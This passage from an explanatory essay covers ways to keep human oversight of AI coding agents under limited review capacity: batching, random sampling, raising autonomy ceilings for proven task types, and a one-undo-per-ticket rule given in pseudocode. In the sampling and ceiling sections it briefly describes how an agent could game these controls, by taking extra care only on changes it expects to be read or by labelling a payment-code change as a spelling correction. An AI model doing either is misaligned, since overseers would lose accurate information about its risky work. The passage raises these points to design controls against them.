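The test ignores several things, including losses the company couldn't survive. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $50, so a $50 review that catches 89% of errors is worth only $44.50 and fails the test. But a $10 million company that takes 10,000 such actions a year without review has about a 1% chance each year of a loss that could bankrupt it, in exchange for a small average saving.

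A bankrupt company also can't pay for all the harm, so its customers bear the rest. A company that counts only its own losses will set L too low, as with the payment company that freezes honest customers' accounts.

The test also leaves out accountability. California's law on denials of medical care requires a licensed professional to make the decision even if software makes fewer mistakes, and the Linux kernel project requires a person to certify the right to submit code. In these cases the human is there to be accountable as well as to catch errors, so a low value of d isn't enough to decide whether to keep the rule.

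### Batching reviews

A reviewer can decide on several related changes together. Suppose each review takes 15 minutes, including five to learn the background, and the team has 375 minutes a day, enough for 25 reviews. If it groups the pull requests in fours that share a background, each group takes 45 minutes and the team can review about 33 a day. Even if learning the background took no time, the team could review only 37, so batching alone can't keep up with 40 arrivals a day.

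Batching can also improve the decision. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) points out that pull requests waiting in the same queue may conflict with, duplicate or depend on one another. A reviewer who sees two fixes for the same fault together can accept the better one.

*Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's reversible changes in a separate copy and holds its outward-facing actions, such as emails, in an outbox. The system checks all the changes and actions together before any take effect. A team could add a single human approval at that point.

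In return, finished work has to wait for the rest of its batch, and the reviewer may pay less attention to one bad change among nine good ones. The reviewer must be able to send back a single item, or they may accept a bad one to avoid delaying the others.

### Sampling low-risk work

The team can instead review all the high-risk changes and a random sample of the rest. If 10 of the 40 daily pull requests are high-risk and reviewers sample 10 of the other 30, they read 20 a day, which is within their capacity. After reading the sample, a person can still formally approve the day's low-risk changes as a group, so every path to "merged" contains a human decision and the reachability test passes.

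But two thirds of the low-risk changes go unread. A reviewer who catches 60% of the faults in what they read would catch only 20% of all the faults in the low-risk group. The sample is better for measuring faults than for catching them. If it turns up a serious fault, the reviewer can hold the whole group, and over time the team learns how often such faults occur. Software has to choose the sample at random after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't take more care with the changes that will be read.

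Sorting by risk also has to rely on facts the agent can't simply assert. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* recommends flagging pull requests with more than 500 added lines, which software can count. But size is only a rough guide, since a one-line change to a login system can do a lot of damage.

### Raising the ceiling for tested tasks

If an agent has a good record on one type of task, the team can let it complete those tasks by itself. GitHub similarly lets administrators choose which files Copilot may approve, and in Cloudflare's design, a human decides whether past runs justify wider permissions.

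The team needs more evidence when a mistake could cost more. If a wrong spelling correction costs $500, the $50 review that catches 89% of errors pays for itself only when more than about 11% of corrections are wrong. About 25 corrections in a row without an error would rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. If a mistake costs $200,000, the break-even rate is 0.028%, and the team would need more than 10,000 correct runs in a row. It would also need to be sure that someone would have noticed any error.

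Raising the ceiling saves the most time because humans no longer decide on those tasks, but it also removes the protection their decision gave. The evidence goes out of date when the team changes the model, the tools or the kind of work it sends, so the team needs to keep checking a sample and lower the ceiling again if errors increase. If the agent classifies the tasks, it can get around the ceiling by calling a change to the payment code a spelling correction.

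### Letting the agent undo its own recent moves

The agent could also take back a move before anyone relies on it:

```
undo(ticket, caller):
    last = latest move in the ticket's log
    if caller did not make that move:              refuse
    if the move is more than an hour old:          refuse
    if a person or automation has responded to it: refuse
    if caller has already used its one undo:       refuse
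    otherwise:  restore the earlier status, log the undo
```

If the agent is allowed one undo per ticket, it can withdraw the export ticket when it finds a fault ten minutes after sending it to review, and no reviewer wastes time on it. The agent still can't mark the ticket "done" or reverse a human's decision. But the status rule is no longer strictly one-way, so the proof that the agent can never return to an earlier state no longer holds. The limit keeps the agent from moving the ticket back and forth, and the log records both moves.

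A more cautious version lets the agent request an undo without carrying it out. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent makes the request through a tool that accepts only a reason for going back, and the request can't change anything. The harness could apply the checks above and then restore the earlier state. Some systems also automate the restoration. *POLAR* (2026) describes one that keeps a list of the agent's actions and reverses them. In another, a language model writes a compensating action for each step in advance. The model can get these actions wrong too, so a team should test them before relying on them.

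*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back the agent's context but can only partly roll back changes to the outside world. If moving the ticket to review automatically emails the customer, the agent can withdraw the ticket a minute later, but the customer will still have the email. The team should delay such emails until the undo period ends, which brings back an hour of the waiting it was trying to avoid.
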